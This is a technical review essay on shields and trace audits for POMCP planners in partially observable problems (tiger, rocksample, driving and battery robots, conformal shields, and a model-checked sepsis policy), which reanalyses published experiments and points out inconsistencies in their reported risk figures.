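*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) gives the example of a robot on a grid with five dead zones that it can't leave. The robot doesn't know which of four squares it started on, and each move may take it one square or two. The shield keeps a list of squares where the robot could be. It blocks a move if, from any of them, the robot might enter a dead zone or end up with no safe way to continue. The chance of moving two squares is 10%, but the shield would be the same if that chance were 40%.

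This makes the model much easier to supply, since an engineer only has to know which transitions are possible. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, explain how accurate the model must be. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the model must include every transition that can occur, and any extra ones just make the shield more cautious. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards, but the formal definition is correct.) If the shield must also keep a goal within reach, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because an imaginary one might be the only apparent route to the goal.

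Even then, the shield can't make the agent reach the goal. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent will eventually reach it if its policy is *fair*, which roughly means that the agent never permanently stops trying an allowed action. POMCP takes whichever action has the best average, so its policy may not be fair.

The number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states, and any general method for finding winning regions takes exponential time in the worst case. Junges and colleagues handle some problems with billions of supports by searching for a large winning region that may not be the largest. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu divide the problem into parts and use a shield for each. They report that this works in environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

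A bigger limitation is that zero risk may be unattainable for the planners considered here. In the tiger problem, any roar may come from the wrong side, so both doors stay in the support of the agent's belief however many roars it hears. A shield that forbids all risk would make the agent listen for ever. Mazzi and colleagues distinguish their method from winning regions on the grounds that their rules can accept an action with a small chance of harm.

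A shield also can't use POMCP's particles in place of the support, because an unlikely state may have no particle and the shield would then treat it as impossible.

### When a neural network reports the state

Many agents use a neural network to estimate the state from camera images. It is hard to model how a runway produces an image and how a network might misread it. Scarbro and colleagues avoid having to model this by using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that makes the network return a set of possible states instead of one.

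The example is an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway, simulated with a small wheeled robot. The network has to distinguish 15 combinations of position and heading. The designer chooses how often the set of possible states should contain the true one, say 95% of the time, and uses images with known states to work out how large the sets have to be. The *conformal shield* then allows an action only if it would be safe enough in every state in the set. If the set includes states on the line and left of it, the shield may allow the aircraft to go straight but not to turn left.

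The 95% figure holds for new images from the same distribution as the calibration images. But a shield changes where the aircraft goes and therefore what its camera sees. If the calibration images came from an unshielded aircraft, the network may be wrong more than 5% of the time once the shield is on. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this. They present a guarantee for each action as a goal, and leave both its proof and a bound for whole runs to future work. The bound of 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ applies only to agents that perceive the state perfectly.

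Requiring more certainty also makes the shield less useful. At 99% or 99.5%, the sets are larger, so they have fewer safe actions in common, and the aircraft gets stuck much more often.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a guarantee for a limited number of steps. They assume the designer knows how the system moves, and they use labelled data to estimate a range for each of the perception network's error rates. The shield tracks a set of beliefs wide enough to account for these ranges. If the true error rates fall within the ranges, every action the shield allows meets a stated minimum level of safety.

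### What a fitted rule guarantees

XPOMCP guarantees only that the thresholds in the finished rule meet the expert's hard requirements. Whether a decision that satisfies the rule is safe depends on those requirements, and the rule for the driving robot shows that they can be inadequate.

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ again stand for a clear, lightly obstructed and heavily obstructed stretch. In their first version of the template, Mazzi and colleagues only required the threshold for p₀ to be at least 0.9. The 2023 version requires the collision risk, r = 0.028p₀ + 0.11p₁ + 0.25p₂, to be below 5%. From a trace of 3,500 decisions, the program produced this rule:

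- go at full speed if and only if p₀ ≥ 0.910 or p₂ ≤ 0.011.

The solver applied the 5% limit to a single belief, the one exactly at both thresholds, where p₀ is 0.910, p₁ is 0.079 and p₂ is 0.011. The rule joins the thresholds with "or", so a belief can satisfy it by meeting one and missing the other. Mazzi and colleagues call the belief at both thresholds the worst case, because it has the lowest p₀ and highest p₂ allowed, but that would be true only if the rule joined the thresholds with "and".

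The table gives the risk for several beliefs at which the shield would allow full speed, using the coefficients printed in the article. The tolerance is 0.10, as in the shielding experiments.

| Clear | Lightly obstructed | Heavily obstructed | Why the shield allows full speed | Risk of collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91.0% | 7.9% | 1.1% | both thresholds met | 3.7% |
| 91% | 0% | 9% | p₀ ≥ 0.910 | 4.8% |
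| 50% | 49% | 1% | p₂ ≤ 0.011 | 7.0% |
| 0% | 99% | 1% | p₂ ≤ 0.011 | 11.1% |
| 77.5% | 19.6% | 2.9% | within the tolerance | 5.1% |
| 85% | 0% | 15% | within the tolerance | 6.1% |

The condition on p₀ is sound by itself, since the risk can't exceed 4.8% when the path is at least 91% likely to be clear. The condition on p₂ ignores light obstruction, which has an 11% chance of causing a crash. It only requires the robot to be nearly sure that the path is not heavily obstructed, so a robot that is 99% sure of light obstruction satisfies the rule at more than twice the permitted risk.

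This is a gap in the guarantee. Mazzi and colleagues do not make this calculation, and they do not report a collision at such a belief. The robot may never hold a belief like this, and if it did, POMCP might well choose a lower speed. But the robot's safety would then depend on the planner's own estimate of the risk, which the shield is supposed to check.

#### A discrepancy in the reported risks

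The article reports the risk at both thresholds as 0.033, but its coefficients give 0.037. The figures also differ for the rules for three other settings of POMCP's exploration constant, where the article reports 0.031, 0.036 and 0.046 and the coefficients give 0.036, 0.040 and 0.052. Since 0.052 is above the 5% limit, the solver should have rejected that rule.

At least one of the published numbers must therefore be wrong. A coefficient of about 0.05 for light obstruction, instead of 0.11, would reproduce three of the four reported risks and come within 0.001 of the fourth. The risk at the belief with 99% light obstruction would then be only 5.2%, and the gap would nearly disappear. However, the article gives 0.11 in both its formula and its template code, and says the coefficients come from its table of collision probabilities.

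#### How the tolerance softens the limit

The last two rows of the table break the rule, but they are close enough to the rule's boundary for the shield to allow them. The belief with a 77.5% chance of a clear path is 0.041 from the boundary and comes from a real trace, in which the robot drove fast at a risk just over the limit. The other belief is hypothetical and about 0.07 away. So even without the condition on p₂, the shield would not strictly enforce the 5% limit.

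A designer could close both gaps by having the shield calculate r for the current belief and block full speed whenever r is 5% or more, with no tolerance. The article describes its shield as checking the risk this way at run time, but the procedure it gives tests only the thresholds and the distance. A direct check would still depend on accurate coefficients. The fitted thresholds could still describe what the planner usually does, but they would no longer have to enforce the limit.

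### What an audit can establish

An audit can test every decision in a trace against the rule, but it can't prove how the planner would act on beliefs it didn't reach in that trace. If the robot never believed in any of the recorded runs that a stretch was lightly obstructed, we can't know from the audit how fast it would drive there if it did.

Statistics can extend the result a little beyond the trace, but only to similar conditions. In the test with the correct exploration constant, none of the robot's 100 runs failed. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. More runs would tighten this bound but would still provide little evidence about a rare belief at which the planner always makes the same mistake.

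*Model checking* can cover what a trace misses. Fixing the policy turns a model of the environment into a *Markov chain*, in which no choices remain and each state leads to the next with known probabilities. A program called a model checker can then calculate the probability of reaching a bad state, taking into account every state the policy can reach in the model. Researchers have used a tool called COOL-MC to do this for a learned policy for treating sepsis.

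Scarbro and colleagues also use a model checker to examine their shielded aircraft. In one version, the aircraft takes the most dangerous sequence of actions that the shield permits. The result is an upper limit, in the model, on the failure rate of any policy behind that shield. Each 30-step calculation took between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds. This is practical because the model is small and a table of the network's errors on test images replaces the camera and the network.

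POMCP is much harder to check in this way because it has no written policy and infinitely many possible beliefs. Mazzi and colleagues mention earlier work that applied *statistical* model checking to it, which estimates the probability from many simulated runs. The estimate has a stated level of confidence, but it still relies on sampling, and they note that the method needs a large number of particles to be reliable.

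A shield can make the planner easier to check if the shield's rules cover every action. Apart from small errors in the particles, the shielded tiger agent can hold only five beliefs before it opens a door. Checking all five confirms that the agent never opens a door at a risk above about 3%. The driving robot's shield restricts only one of the robot's three speeds, so POMCP still makes most of the decisions, and nobody can list them in advance.

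A trace from real operation can reveal that a model is wrong, but a model checker that uses the model, or a shield built from it, can't. If the log of the water tank shows 3 litres per second flowing in, the engineer knows that the proof no longer applies. Mazzi and colleagues recorded their traces in the same kind of simulator that POMCP uses for planning, so their audits could find the planner's bad decisions but not mistakes in the simulator.

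## Experiments on finding bad decisions in recorded traces

Measuring how well an audit finds bad decisions requires knowing which decisions are bad. Mazzi and colleagues therefore ran the POMCP planner with a parameter deliberately set wrong, recorded what it did, and checked whether XPOMCP identified the bad decisions.

### Planting the faults

Mazzi and colleagues lowered the exploration constant c in three of their four test problems. With a low c, the planner may hardly retry an action that does badly in its first few simulations, and so settle on a worse one. Whether this happens depends on which futures the simulator draws, so a faulty planner can behave normally for most of a trace. Mazzi and colleagues consider a wrong value of c a common mistake in practice.

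The fourth problem, rocksample, is less sensitive to c because POMCP uses extra heuristics there to steer the search towards promising actions. The experiments on rocksample instead use fewer simulations, a tempting change because it makes the planner faster.

Both faults are realistic but similar, since each makes the search less reliable while leaving the planner's model of the world correct.

### An answer key for the tiger problem

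The tiger problem is small enough to solve exactly, so every recorded decision can be compared with the optimal one. Mazzi and colleagues recorded 50 traces of 1,000 games for each of four values of c, using 32,768 particles and at most ten steps per game. The planner made no errors when c had its correct value of 110, and its error rate rose to 0.04% at 85, 2% at 65 and 24% at 40.

The experiments compared XPOMCP with Isolation Forest, a standard program for finding anomalies. Isolation Forest splits the data repeatedly at random points and counts how many splits it takes to separate each item from all the others. An unusual item tends to need only a few. Here each item was one step of a trace, made up of a belief and an action. The program needs no expert and no examples of errors, but the user has to specify what share of the items to flag.

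The comparison uses three scores, for all of which 1 is perfect:

- *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen error looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen good decision. Guessing would give 0.5.
- *Average precision* is the share of flags that are correct, averaged over settings from strict to lenient.
- *F1* combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors that the detector finds, at one particular setting.

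| c | Error rate | AUC, XPOMCP | AUC, Isolation Forest | Average precision, XPOMCP | Average precision, Isolation Forest | Best F1, XPOMCP | Best F1, Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.993 | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.057 | 0.979 | 0.020 |
| 65 | 2% | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.539 | 0.999 | 0.771 |
| 40 | 24% | 0.995 | 0.675 | 0.987 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.437 |

XPOMCP did almost perfectly at all three error rates. Isolation Forest came closest to matching it at c = 65, where most of the errors were cases of the agent opening a door without listening first. Such decisions are rare and look alike, so they are easy to separate from the rest. Even so, judging by the published scores, about a third of Isolation Forest's flags were false alarms.

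At c = 40, errors were no longer rare, so a program that looks for unusual items had difficulty detecting them. It performed best when it flagged half of all decisions. This caught about two-thirds of the errors, but two out of three flagged decisions were not errors.

Isolation Forest might have scored better at c = 85 with a finer choice of settings. A typical trace there contained only one or two errors, and the method flagged about 1% of the steps, so nearly all of its flags had to be false alarms. Mazzi and colleagues tried 100 settings spread evenly between 0 and 50%, so the lowest one above zero was about 0.5%, more than ten times the real error rate. The AUC of 0.964 suggests that Isolation Forest ranked the errors as fairly suspicious but did worse at choosing the cutoff for flagging steps.

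Isolation Forest took about 0.7 seconds per trace, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for XPOMCP. The difference hardly matters for an offline audit.

#### One trace in detail

In the trace behind the tiger rule discussed earlier, XPOMCP flagged 637 of the 1,058 decisions that broke the rule. According to the answer key, these were exactly the planner's real errors. Isolation Forest had an F1 of 0.59 on the same trace.

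This is good evidence for using a tolerance, since without one the other 421 violations (40%) would all have been false alarms.

#### How much the expert contributed

It is less clear how much the fitting helped. The expert's requirement of more than 90% confidence already rules out the faulty planner's two typical mistakes, opening a door at 50% and at 85%. A one-line search for doors opened with too little confidence would find them. The fitted threshold of 96.6% describes when the planner normally opens a door, but it isn't needed to catch these errors.

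Isolation Forest used no expert knowledge, and Mazzi and colleagues say they chose it to measure the benefit of that knowledge. The experiment shows that the benefit is large, but they did not test another detector with the same knowledge, so we can't conclude that XPOMCP would outperform one.

They also used the answer key to choose the tolerance. They fitted rules to 5 traces, tried 100 tolerances on the other 45, and reported the F1 for the one that did best there. An engineer with a real planner would have no answer key. I doubt this made much difference in the tiger problem, where the violations lie at distances near 0, 0.15 and 0.4, and any tolerance that separates the first two groups gives almost the same flags. AUC and average precision, which don't depend on picking one tolerance, were just as high. The choice could matter a lot in a problem without such clear groups.

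### Rocksample with too few simulations

In rocksample, a robot moves around an 11 × 11 grid containing 11 rocks, some valuable and some worthless. It knows where the rocks are and can check their value with a sensor that becomes less accurate with distance. The reward is +10 for sampling a valuable rock and −100 for sampling a worthless one. The problem has 247,808 states, too many to solve exactly, so there is no exact solution to check the robot's decisions against.

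The template covered only the riskiest action, sampling a rock. The robot should sample if and only if it is at a rock it hasn't sampled and its confidence that the rock is valuable is at least u. The expert required u to be at least 0.8. Mazzi and colleagues then fitted u to traces made with different numbers of simulations.

| Simulations per decision | Fitted u | Samplings below u | Unnecessary checks above u |
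|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | 0.835 | 0 | 1 |
| 131,072 | 0.818 | 0 | 4 |
| 65,536 | 0.827 | 0 | 3 |
| 32,768 | 0.800 | 0 | 7 |
| 16,384 | 0.801 | 15 | 0 |
| 8,192 | 0.800 | 35 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 0.800 | 135 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 0.801 | 237 | 1 |

For an engineer who wants a faster planner, the table suggests that 32,768 simulations are enough to avoid unsafe samplings, and that unsafe samplings increase steeply below that number. The two kinds of violation also call for different responses, because an unnecessary check wastes a little time, while an unsafe sampling can incur a penalty of 100.

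In the five lowest rows, though, u is at or just above the expert's minimum of 0.8. As in the tiger problem, the expert's requirement largely determined what the audit counted as unsafe. With a lower minimum, the solver might well have chosen a lower threshold for the worst traces.

The minimum also looks too lenient. With the rewards that Mazzi and colleagues give, sampling a rock at 80% confidence loses 12 on average, and sampling pays only above 91%. Zero unsafe samplings therefore means that the robot stayed above the expert's limit, which isn't the same as making no bad gambles. (Even the planner with the most simulations has a fitted threshold of only 0.835, so it is also possible that the article misprints the penalty.)

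### Driving speed and battery charge

The other two problems have no answer key either, but their robots can visibly fail by crashing or running out of power, which provides a rough check on the audit. Mazzi and colleagues ran 100 journeys for each setting. The correct value of c is 103 for the driving problem and 60 for the battery problem.

| Problem | c | Failed journeys out of 100 | Unexpected decisions | Fitted rule |
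|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 103 | 0 | 2 | full speed if clear ≥ 0.911 or heavily obstructed ≤ 0.007 |
| Driving | 90 | 1 | 4 | full speed if clear ≥ 0.910 or heavily obstructed ≤ 0.011 |
| Driving | 70 | 9 | 51 | full speed if clear ≥ 0.898 or heavily obstructed ≤ 0.027 |
| Driving | 50 | 31 | 171 | full speed if clear ≥ 0.828 or heavily obstructed ≤ 0.070 |
| Battery | 60 | 0 | 6 | recharge if chance of reaching next station < 0.9897 |
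| Battery | 20 | 1 | 25 | recharge if chance of reaching next station < 0.9899 |
| Battery | 5 | 11 | 322 | recharge if chance of reaching next station < 0.9897 |

Failures and unexpected decisions increase together in both problems, as one would hope, but this is weak evidence about any particular flag. The article does not report whether the failed journeys were the ones with flagged decisions, and a robot can crash after a reasonable decision.

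In the table, the battery threshold hardly changes as the planner gets worse, so all three traces are held to nearly the same standard, but the driving rule becomes laxer. At c = 50, it accepts full speed when the chance of heavy obstruction is as high as 7%, ten times the figure for the correctly set planner. The count of 171 would probably be higher if the audit had used the correctly set planner's rule. If a trace from a trusted version is available, it is better to fit the rule to that trace and use it to audit the others.

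#### Which driving decisions stood out

Of the 3,500 decisions in the trace with c set to 90, 33 broke the rule, 4 of them by more than the tolerance of 0.1. The table lists the six violations furthest from the rule. The last column, which is not in the article, gives the risk of a collision at full speed for each belief, calculated with the article's formula.

| Clear | Lightly obstructed | Heavily obstructed | Distance from the rule | Flagged | Risk of collision |
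|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.5% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 0.353 | yes | 12.9% |
| 26.1% | 46.1% | 27.8% | 0.309 | yes | 12.8% |
| 67.1% | 19.8% | 13.1% | 0.172 | yes | 7.3% |
| 67.8% | 22.8% | 9.4% | 0.139 | yes | 6.8% |
| 77.5% | 19.6% | 2.9% | 0.041 | no | 5.1% |
| 83.2% | 12.7% | 4.1% | 0.035 | no | 4.8% |

In the first two cases, the robot drove at full speed with almost no information about what lay ahead. An engineer could see from these lines alone that something was wrong with the planner, but not that c was the cause.

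The audit ranked the decisions in the same order as their risk, and all four flagged decisions exceeded the 5% limit. They would still exceed it with the lower coefficient for light obstruction that the reported risks seem to imply. The Hellinger distance does not account for collisions, so this agreement with the risks gives the flags some independent support. Any tolerance between about 0.05 and 0.13 would have flagged the same four decisions.

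In their earlier paper, Mazzi and colleagues also plotted the decisions on a two-dimensional map that places similar beliefs close together. Two of the four flagged decisions were near clusters of ordinary full-speed decisions, and some isolated points were not flagged. A detector that flags only isolated points could therefore have missed those two decisions.

#### The same belief, flagged in one trace and not in another

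Whether the audit flags a decision also depends on the rest of the trace. The supplement to the earlier paper contains a second, smaller audit of ten journeys and 350 decisions. Three decisions broke the rule fitted to that trace. In one, the robot drove at full speed with a belief of 67.8% clear, 22.8% lightly obstructed and 9.4% heavily obstructed, as in the fourth row above. The audit didn't flag this decision because its distance from the rule was only 0.029.

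The earlier paper's audit of all 100 journeys used the same template and tolerance, and it did flag that belief. With less evidence, the solver fitted different thresholds, and the resulting rule came much closer to permitting the decision. The collision risk was 6.8% in both cases, so checking each decision directly against the 5% limit, as suggested earlier for the shield, would have caught it in both audits.

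The earlier paper used a longer rule template, with an extra condition that allowed full speed on stretches that were probably clear and, if not, probably only lightly obstructed. The 2023 article drops this condition but reports the same 33 violations and the same distances to four decimal places. These figures probably come from the longer rule, because the distance of 0.041 is slightly too small for the shorter one.

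#### Wasteful decisions in the battery audit

The battery robot travels along 35 stretches, with charging stations three to six stretches apart. Its gauge reads too high 5% of the time and too low another 5%. The reward is −5 for recharging, −100 for running out of power, and +100 for reaching the end.

At c = 5, the audit flagged 322 decisions, but 122 were repeated recharges at the same station, which are pointless and lower the return but aren't dangerous. Mazzi and colleagues don't break down the other 200. The total therefore counts odd decisions, and an engineer would have to sort them to learn how many were seriously risky. The repeated recharges are still useful to find, and a search for dangerous decisions alone would have missed them.

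### Learning the rules without a template

All of these audits start with an expert who knows roughly what a good decision looks like. Mazzi and colleagues consider this a strength because it lets people ask their own questions about a policy, but also a limitation because an expert may be biased, and in some problems even experts don't know what the rule should look like. They suggest *inductive logic programming* as a possible way around this, but note that it needs much more data to give reliable results and is hard to combine with explicit limits on risk, so they still regard templates written by people as important.

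Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that reproduce a set of examples. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to policies that agents have learned by trial and error. (Farinelli co-wrote both this paper and the one on XPOMCP.) Each recorded step becomes an example for which the rules should produce the action the agent took and no other. A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

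The expert no longer has to propose the form of the rule, but still has to supply the terms used in it. For a car at a junction, these include "another vehicle is crossing" and "another vehicle is closer than a given distance". Using these terms, ILASP learned that the car adjusts its speed mainly according to its distance from crossing vehicles, and accelerates only if none is in the way.

The results were mixed in a harder test, in which two robots fetch shelves in a warehouse. Many of the learned rules are easy to read and seem sensible. For example, one makes a robot move forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Veronese and colleagues also measured the *activation rate*, which is how often the rules led to the action the robot took. It rose from around 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%, so even the best set of rules did not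 account for about 70% of the robots' actions.

The activation rate may also overstate how well the rules match the robot's choices. It counts the times the robot moved forward when the rules recommended it, but doesn't subtract the times the rules recommended moving forward and the robot did something else. A rule that always recommended moving forward would therefore have a perfect activation rate for that action.

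Veronese and colleagues use their rules to study how policies develop, but do not test whether the rules can be used to find bad decisions. I think they would work poorly on a planner like the faulty tiger agent. A rule learned only from behaviour describes what the agent tends to do, so if the agent often opens a door after one roar, the rule will include that. XPOMCP could flag 24% of a trace as wrong because an expert had specified in advance what was unacceptable.

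### Auditing a sepsis policy through its model

A policy can also have a weakness even if it always makes the best available decision. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) found a possible example by examining a policy directly, without recorded traces. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors treat with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

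The study uses a published model built from the records of about 17,000 patients. Nearly all of its 717 states represent groups of patients in similar condition, as described by 47 measurements. Each of the 25 possible treatments combines one of five levels of fluids with one of five levels of vasopressors.

Gross first used a model checker to find the limits of what any policy could achieve. The best possible policy gives patients an 87.5% chance of survival, and the worst gives them 63.3%. Whatever the treatment, at least 44% of patients in the model reach a state of severe organ dysfunction, and at least 5% die without ever reaching one. An auditor can use these figures to avoid blaming a policy for harm that no policy could have prevented.

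He then trained a neural network to choose treatments. It began by imitating the best policy and continued to learn behind a shield that replaced any treatment that was not optimal. With the finished network as the policy, the model checker calculated exact probabilities:

- 87.5% of patients survive, which matches the best possible policy.
- 21.6% survive without ever receiving treatment.
- 54.1% receive the maximum level of fluids without vasopressors at some point.
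- 10.3% receive the maximum level of both at some point.

The network therefore made no bad decisions affecting survival, and an audit that compared it with an exact policy, as in the tiger problem, would have found none.

Gross also examined which measurements the network relied on. Gross first disconnected one measurement at a time and recalculated the chance of survival, which fell most when the measurement removed was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross also shuffled the values of one measurement among the states to see how the network's choices changed. The previous fluid dose was the most important measurement in 93.4% of states.

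Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That could work well in this model, where past doses and patients' conditions are closely linked, but fail in a hospital where they are not.

There is strong evidence that the network relies heavily on one measurement, the previous dose, but the reason is less certain. The network only had to learn the right treatment for 716 fixed sets of measurements, so it might be using the previous dose largely as a label to tell them apart. That would also generalise badly, but for a different reason. Gross did not test the policy on patients outside the model, so we don't know how much the reliance would matter. He also reports that every patient passes through at least one state where the previous dose matters most, but this adds little because nearly all states are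 like that.

The records behind the model date from 2001 to 2012, and grouping patients into a few hundred states discards much of the detail. Gross repeats a warning from the model's creators against using it to guide medical practice. COOL-MC also requires a policy that depends only on the current state, so it cannot be used with POMCP.

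## Experiments on blocking a planner's risky actions

Mazzi and colleagues tested their shields on the same four problems as their audits, with the same planted faults. For each setting, they recorded a trace of the unshielded planner, fitted a rule to it, and ran the same faulty planner again behind a shield built from that rule. Each comparison covers 1,000 games of the tiger problem or 100 runs of another problem.

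| Problem | Setting | Return without shield | Return with shield | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | c = 110 (correct) | 3.702 | 3.702 | 0 |
| Tiger | c = 85 | 3.604 | 3.702 | 4 |
| Tiger | c = 65 | 3.273 | 3.702 | 113 |
| Tiger | c = 40 | −4.173 | 3.702 | 647 |
| Rocksample | 16,384 simulations | 13.01 | 13.14 | 15 |
| Rocksample | 8,192 simulations | 12.32 | 12.39 | 35 |
| Rocksample | 4,096 simulations | 10.21 | 11.98 | 135 |
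| Rocksample | 2,048 simulations | 8.83 | 10.25 | 237 |
| Driving | c = 103 (correct) | 24.716 | 26.045 | 7 |
| Driving | c = 90 | 18.030 | 22.680 | 12 |
| Driving | c = 70 | 4.943 | 8.970 | 51 |
| Driving | c = 50 | 0.692 | 1.638 | 171 |
| Battery | c = 60 (correct) | 46.79 | 48.82 | 6 |
| Battery | c = 20 | 34.49 | 43.04 | 22 |
| Battery | c = 5 | 30.29 | 42.52 | 155 |

(The article's table labels the third tiger row c = 60, but its text gives the value as 65.)

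The average return was never lower with the shield than without it. Mazzi and colleagues report statistically significant gains for all three faulty tiger settings, for rocksample with 4,096 or 2,048 simulations, and for driving at every setting except c = 50. They don't mention significance for the battery problem, but each gain there is more than four times the combined margin of error, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

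The shields needed little computing time. Fitting one took from 3 seconds for the battery robot to about 50 seconds for the driving robot, whose planner ran at practically the same speed with and without it. In rocksample, the shield raised the average running time by 8% to 20%, perhaps because a robot that is not yet allowed to sample a rock spends more steps checking it. The battery robot's planner ran faster with a shield when c was wrong.

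### What the gains amount to

In the tiger problem with c = 40, the shield raised the average return by 7.9 points per game. Finding the treasure instead of the tiger is worth 110 points, so the agent must have met the tiger in at least 7 fewer games out of every 100. The shielded returns match those of the correct policy to three decimal places because Mazzi and colleagues used a fixed random seed and the shield leaves one legal action at each belief.

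The gain at c = 85 is much weaker evidence. The total gain over 1,000 games was 98 points, about what the agent would gain by avoiding the tiger once. The shield intervened four times, so at most four games can have turned out differently. If one avoided tiger accounts for nearly all of the gain, the paired t-test that Mazzi and colleagues used would give a t-value of about 0.9, below the roughly 2 needed for significance. Opening a door too early is still a mistake, but this experiment can't rule out luck as the explanation for the shield's benefit at this setting.

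The intervention counts may actually be counts of bad decisions in the unshielded runs. The article describes them as the number of times the shield altered a decision, which is hard to know with a pre-emptive shield. All four rocksample counts equal the numbers of unsafe samplings that the audit found in the unshielded traces, and two of the driving counts, 51 and 171, also match the audit's.

Some driving gains look too large for the number of interventions. Even on a heavily obstructed stretch, driving at full speed causes a crash only 25% of the time, and a crash costs 100 points. Blocking 12 such moves over 100 journeys should therefore add at most 3 points to the average return, but at c = 90 the return rose by 4.65. Luck may explain part of the difference. The shield may also have improved decisions that aren't counted as interventions, because when full speed is illegal, POMCP spends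 all its simulations on the two slower speeds and can compare them more accurately.

### Blocking compared with repair

An engineer who audited one of these planners and traced its bad decisions to c could reset c to the correct value. The experiments show the result of that repair, since each problem with a wrong c also has a row for the correct one. The last column below gives the share of the lost return that the shield recovered. For example, at c = 90 the driving robot lost 6.69 points compared with the correctly set planner, and the shield recovered 4.65 of them.

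| Problem | Faulty | Faulty with shield | Repaired | Repaired with shield | Share recovered by the shield alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, c = 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 100% |
| Driving, c = 90 | 18.03 | 22.68 | 24.72 | 26.05 | 70% |
| Driving, c = 70 | 4.94 | 8.97 | 24.72 | 26.05 | 20% |
| Driving, c = 50 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 24.72 | 26.05 | 4% |
| Battery, c = 20 | 34.49 | 43.04 | 46.79 | 48.82 | 70% |
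| Battery, c = 5 | 30.29 | 42.52 | 46.79 | 48.82 | 74% |

Repair beat the shield in every driving and battery row, and the two together did best. The article's percentages can give a different impression. The 137% increase it reports for driving at c = 50 is the second-largest in the study, but that is a rise from 0.69 to 1.64, while the repaired planner earns 24.72.

Of course, the repair is available only to someone who finds the cause, which the audit doesn't identify. A shield works without a diagnosis.

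#### Why the driving shield fell behind

The driving shield recovered less of the loss as the fault got worse. Mazzi and colleagues explain that this is because its only rule concerns full speed. At c = 50, the planner also made many bad decisions at low and medium speed, such as crawling along a clear path, and the shield allowed all of them. The tiger shield didn't have this gap because it has a rule for every action.

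Needless slowness alone can't explain the shielded planner's average of 1.64 points, so the robot must still have crashed often. Its reward for each stretch is the stretch's length multiplied by 1, 2 or 3, depending on its speed, and the slowest speed never causes a crash. A journey has 35 stretches of at least 0.6 metres each, so a robot that crawled the whole way would earn at least 10 points with a discount factor of 0.95.

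Some of those crashes probably happened at medium speed, which has no rule. Others may have been at full speed, because the rule fitted to this trace was the most lenient of the four and allowed a 7% chance of heavy obstruction. A shield fitted to a trace from the correctly set planner would have been stricter, but Mazzi and colleagues did not test that combination.

#### Why the battery shield kept up

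The battery shield also has only one rule, for recharging, but it recovered about as much of the loss at c = 5 as at c = 20. Recharging is the decision that matters most in this problem, and the rule covers both of the faulty planner's recharging mistakes, which were recharging twice at the same station and driving on with too little power.

The article reports the number of failed journeys only for the unshielded planner, which failed on 11 out of 100 at c = 5. The shielded planner's returns, which averaged 42.5 ± 0.36, suggest that none of its journeys failed. A failed journey has a return below zero, so a single one would have pushed the standard deviation of the returns above 4. The article calls the 0.36 a standard deviation, and even if it is actually a standard error, the standard deviation was only 3.6.

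The shield that Mazzi and colleagues ran probably also forced robots to recharge, although the published procedure omits this step. No robot ran out of power, which would have been unlikely if the shield had only stopped needless recharges.

#### When the repair is expensive

In rocksample, the planner's fault is that it runs too few simulations, and running more makes it slower. With 2,048 simulations and a shield, the robot earned 10.25 in an average running time of 2.43 seconds. Without a shield, it needed 4,096 simulations and 4.12 seconds to earn 10.21. With 4,096 simulations and a shield, it earned 11.98 in 4.64 seconds. An unshielded planner with 8,192 simulations earned slightly more, 12.32, but took 8.05 seconds.

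In this problem, the shield improved the planner about as much as doubling the number of simulations. It may be the only fix available for a robot with a slow processor. The unshielded planner with 16,384 simulations still did better than either shielded planner with the fewest simulations, so the shield did not entirely replace a long search.

### When a shield raises the return and when it can't

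A shield could not increase the expected return of a planner that always chose the best action. If Q(b, a) is the expected return from taking action a at belief b and acting optimally afterwards, this planner's expected return at b is the maximum of Q(b, a) over all actions. A shield removes some of those actions, so the maximum over the rest can't be higher, and it is lower if the shield forbids every action that achieves the original maximum.

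POMCP only estimates Q, so it sometimes picks an action whose estimate is too high. Blocking that action helps if the replacement's true value is higher. A shield therefore raises the average return when the losses it prevents exceed the return lost by forbidding good actions.

The XPOMCP experiments favour the shield because the planners were faulty or ran too few simulations, and the rules contained knowledge that the search lacked. For example, the battery rule calculates the exact chance of reaching the next station, while POMCP has to estimate it from randomly simulated futures. Even the correctly set driving planner had room for improvement, because its simulations occasionally misjudged the risk of driving fast.

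The rewards were also consistent with the rules. A crash, an empty battery and a worthless rock each lost the planner 100 points, so an action that was too risky for the expert usually lowered the return as well. When a reward function barely penalises the harm that the shield prevents, the safer action can have the lower return.

### Four shields for the same planner

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) tested POMCP on problems of this kind. In one, a robot crosses a grid with obstacles to reach a flag. It gains 1,000 points for reaching the flag, loses 1 for each step, and loses only 5 for hitting an obstacle. A planner that maximises return should hit an obstacle if that saves more than five steps.

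Sheng and colleagues built shields that use winning regions like those of Junges and colleagues, and so allow no risk. They made four versions by combining two ways of calculating the region with two ways of using it.

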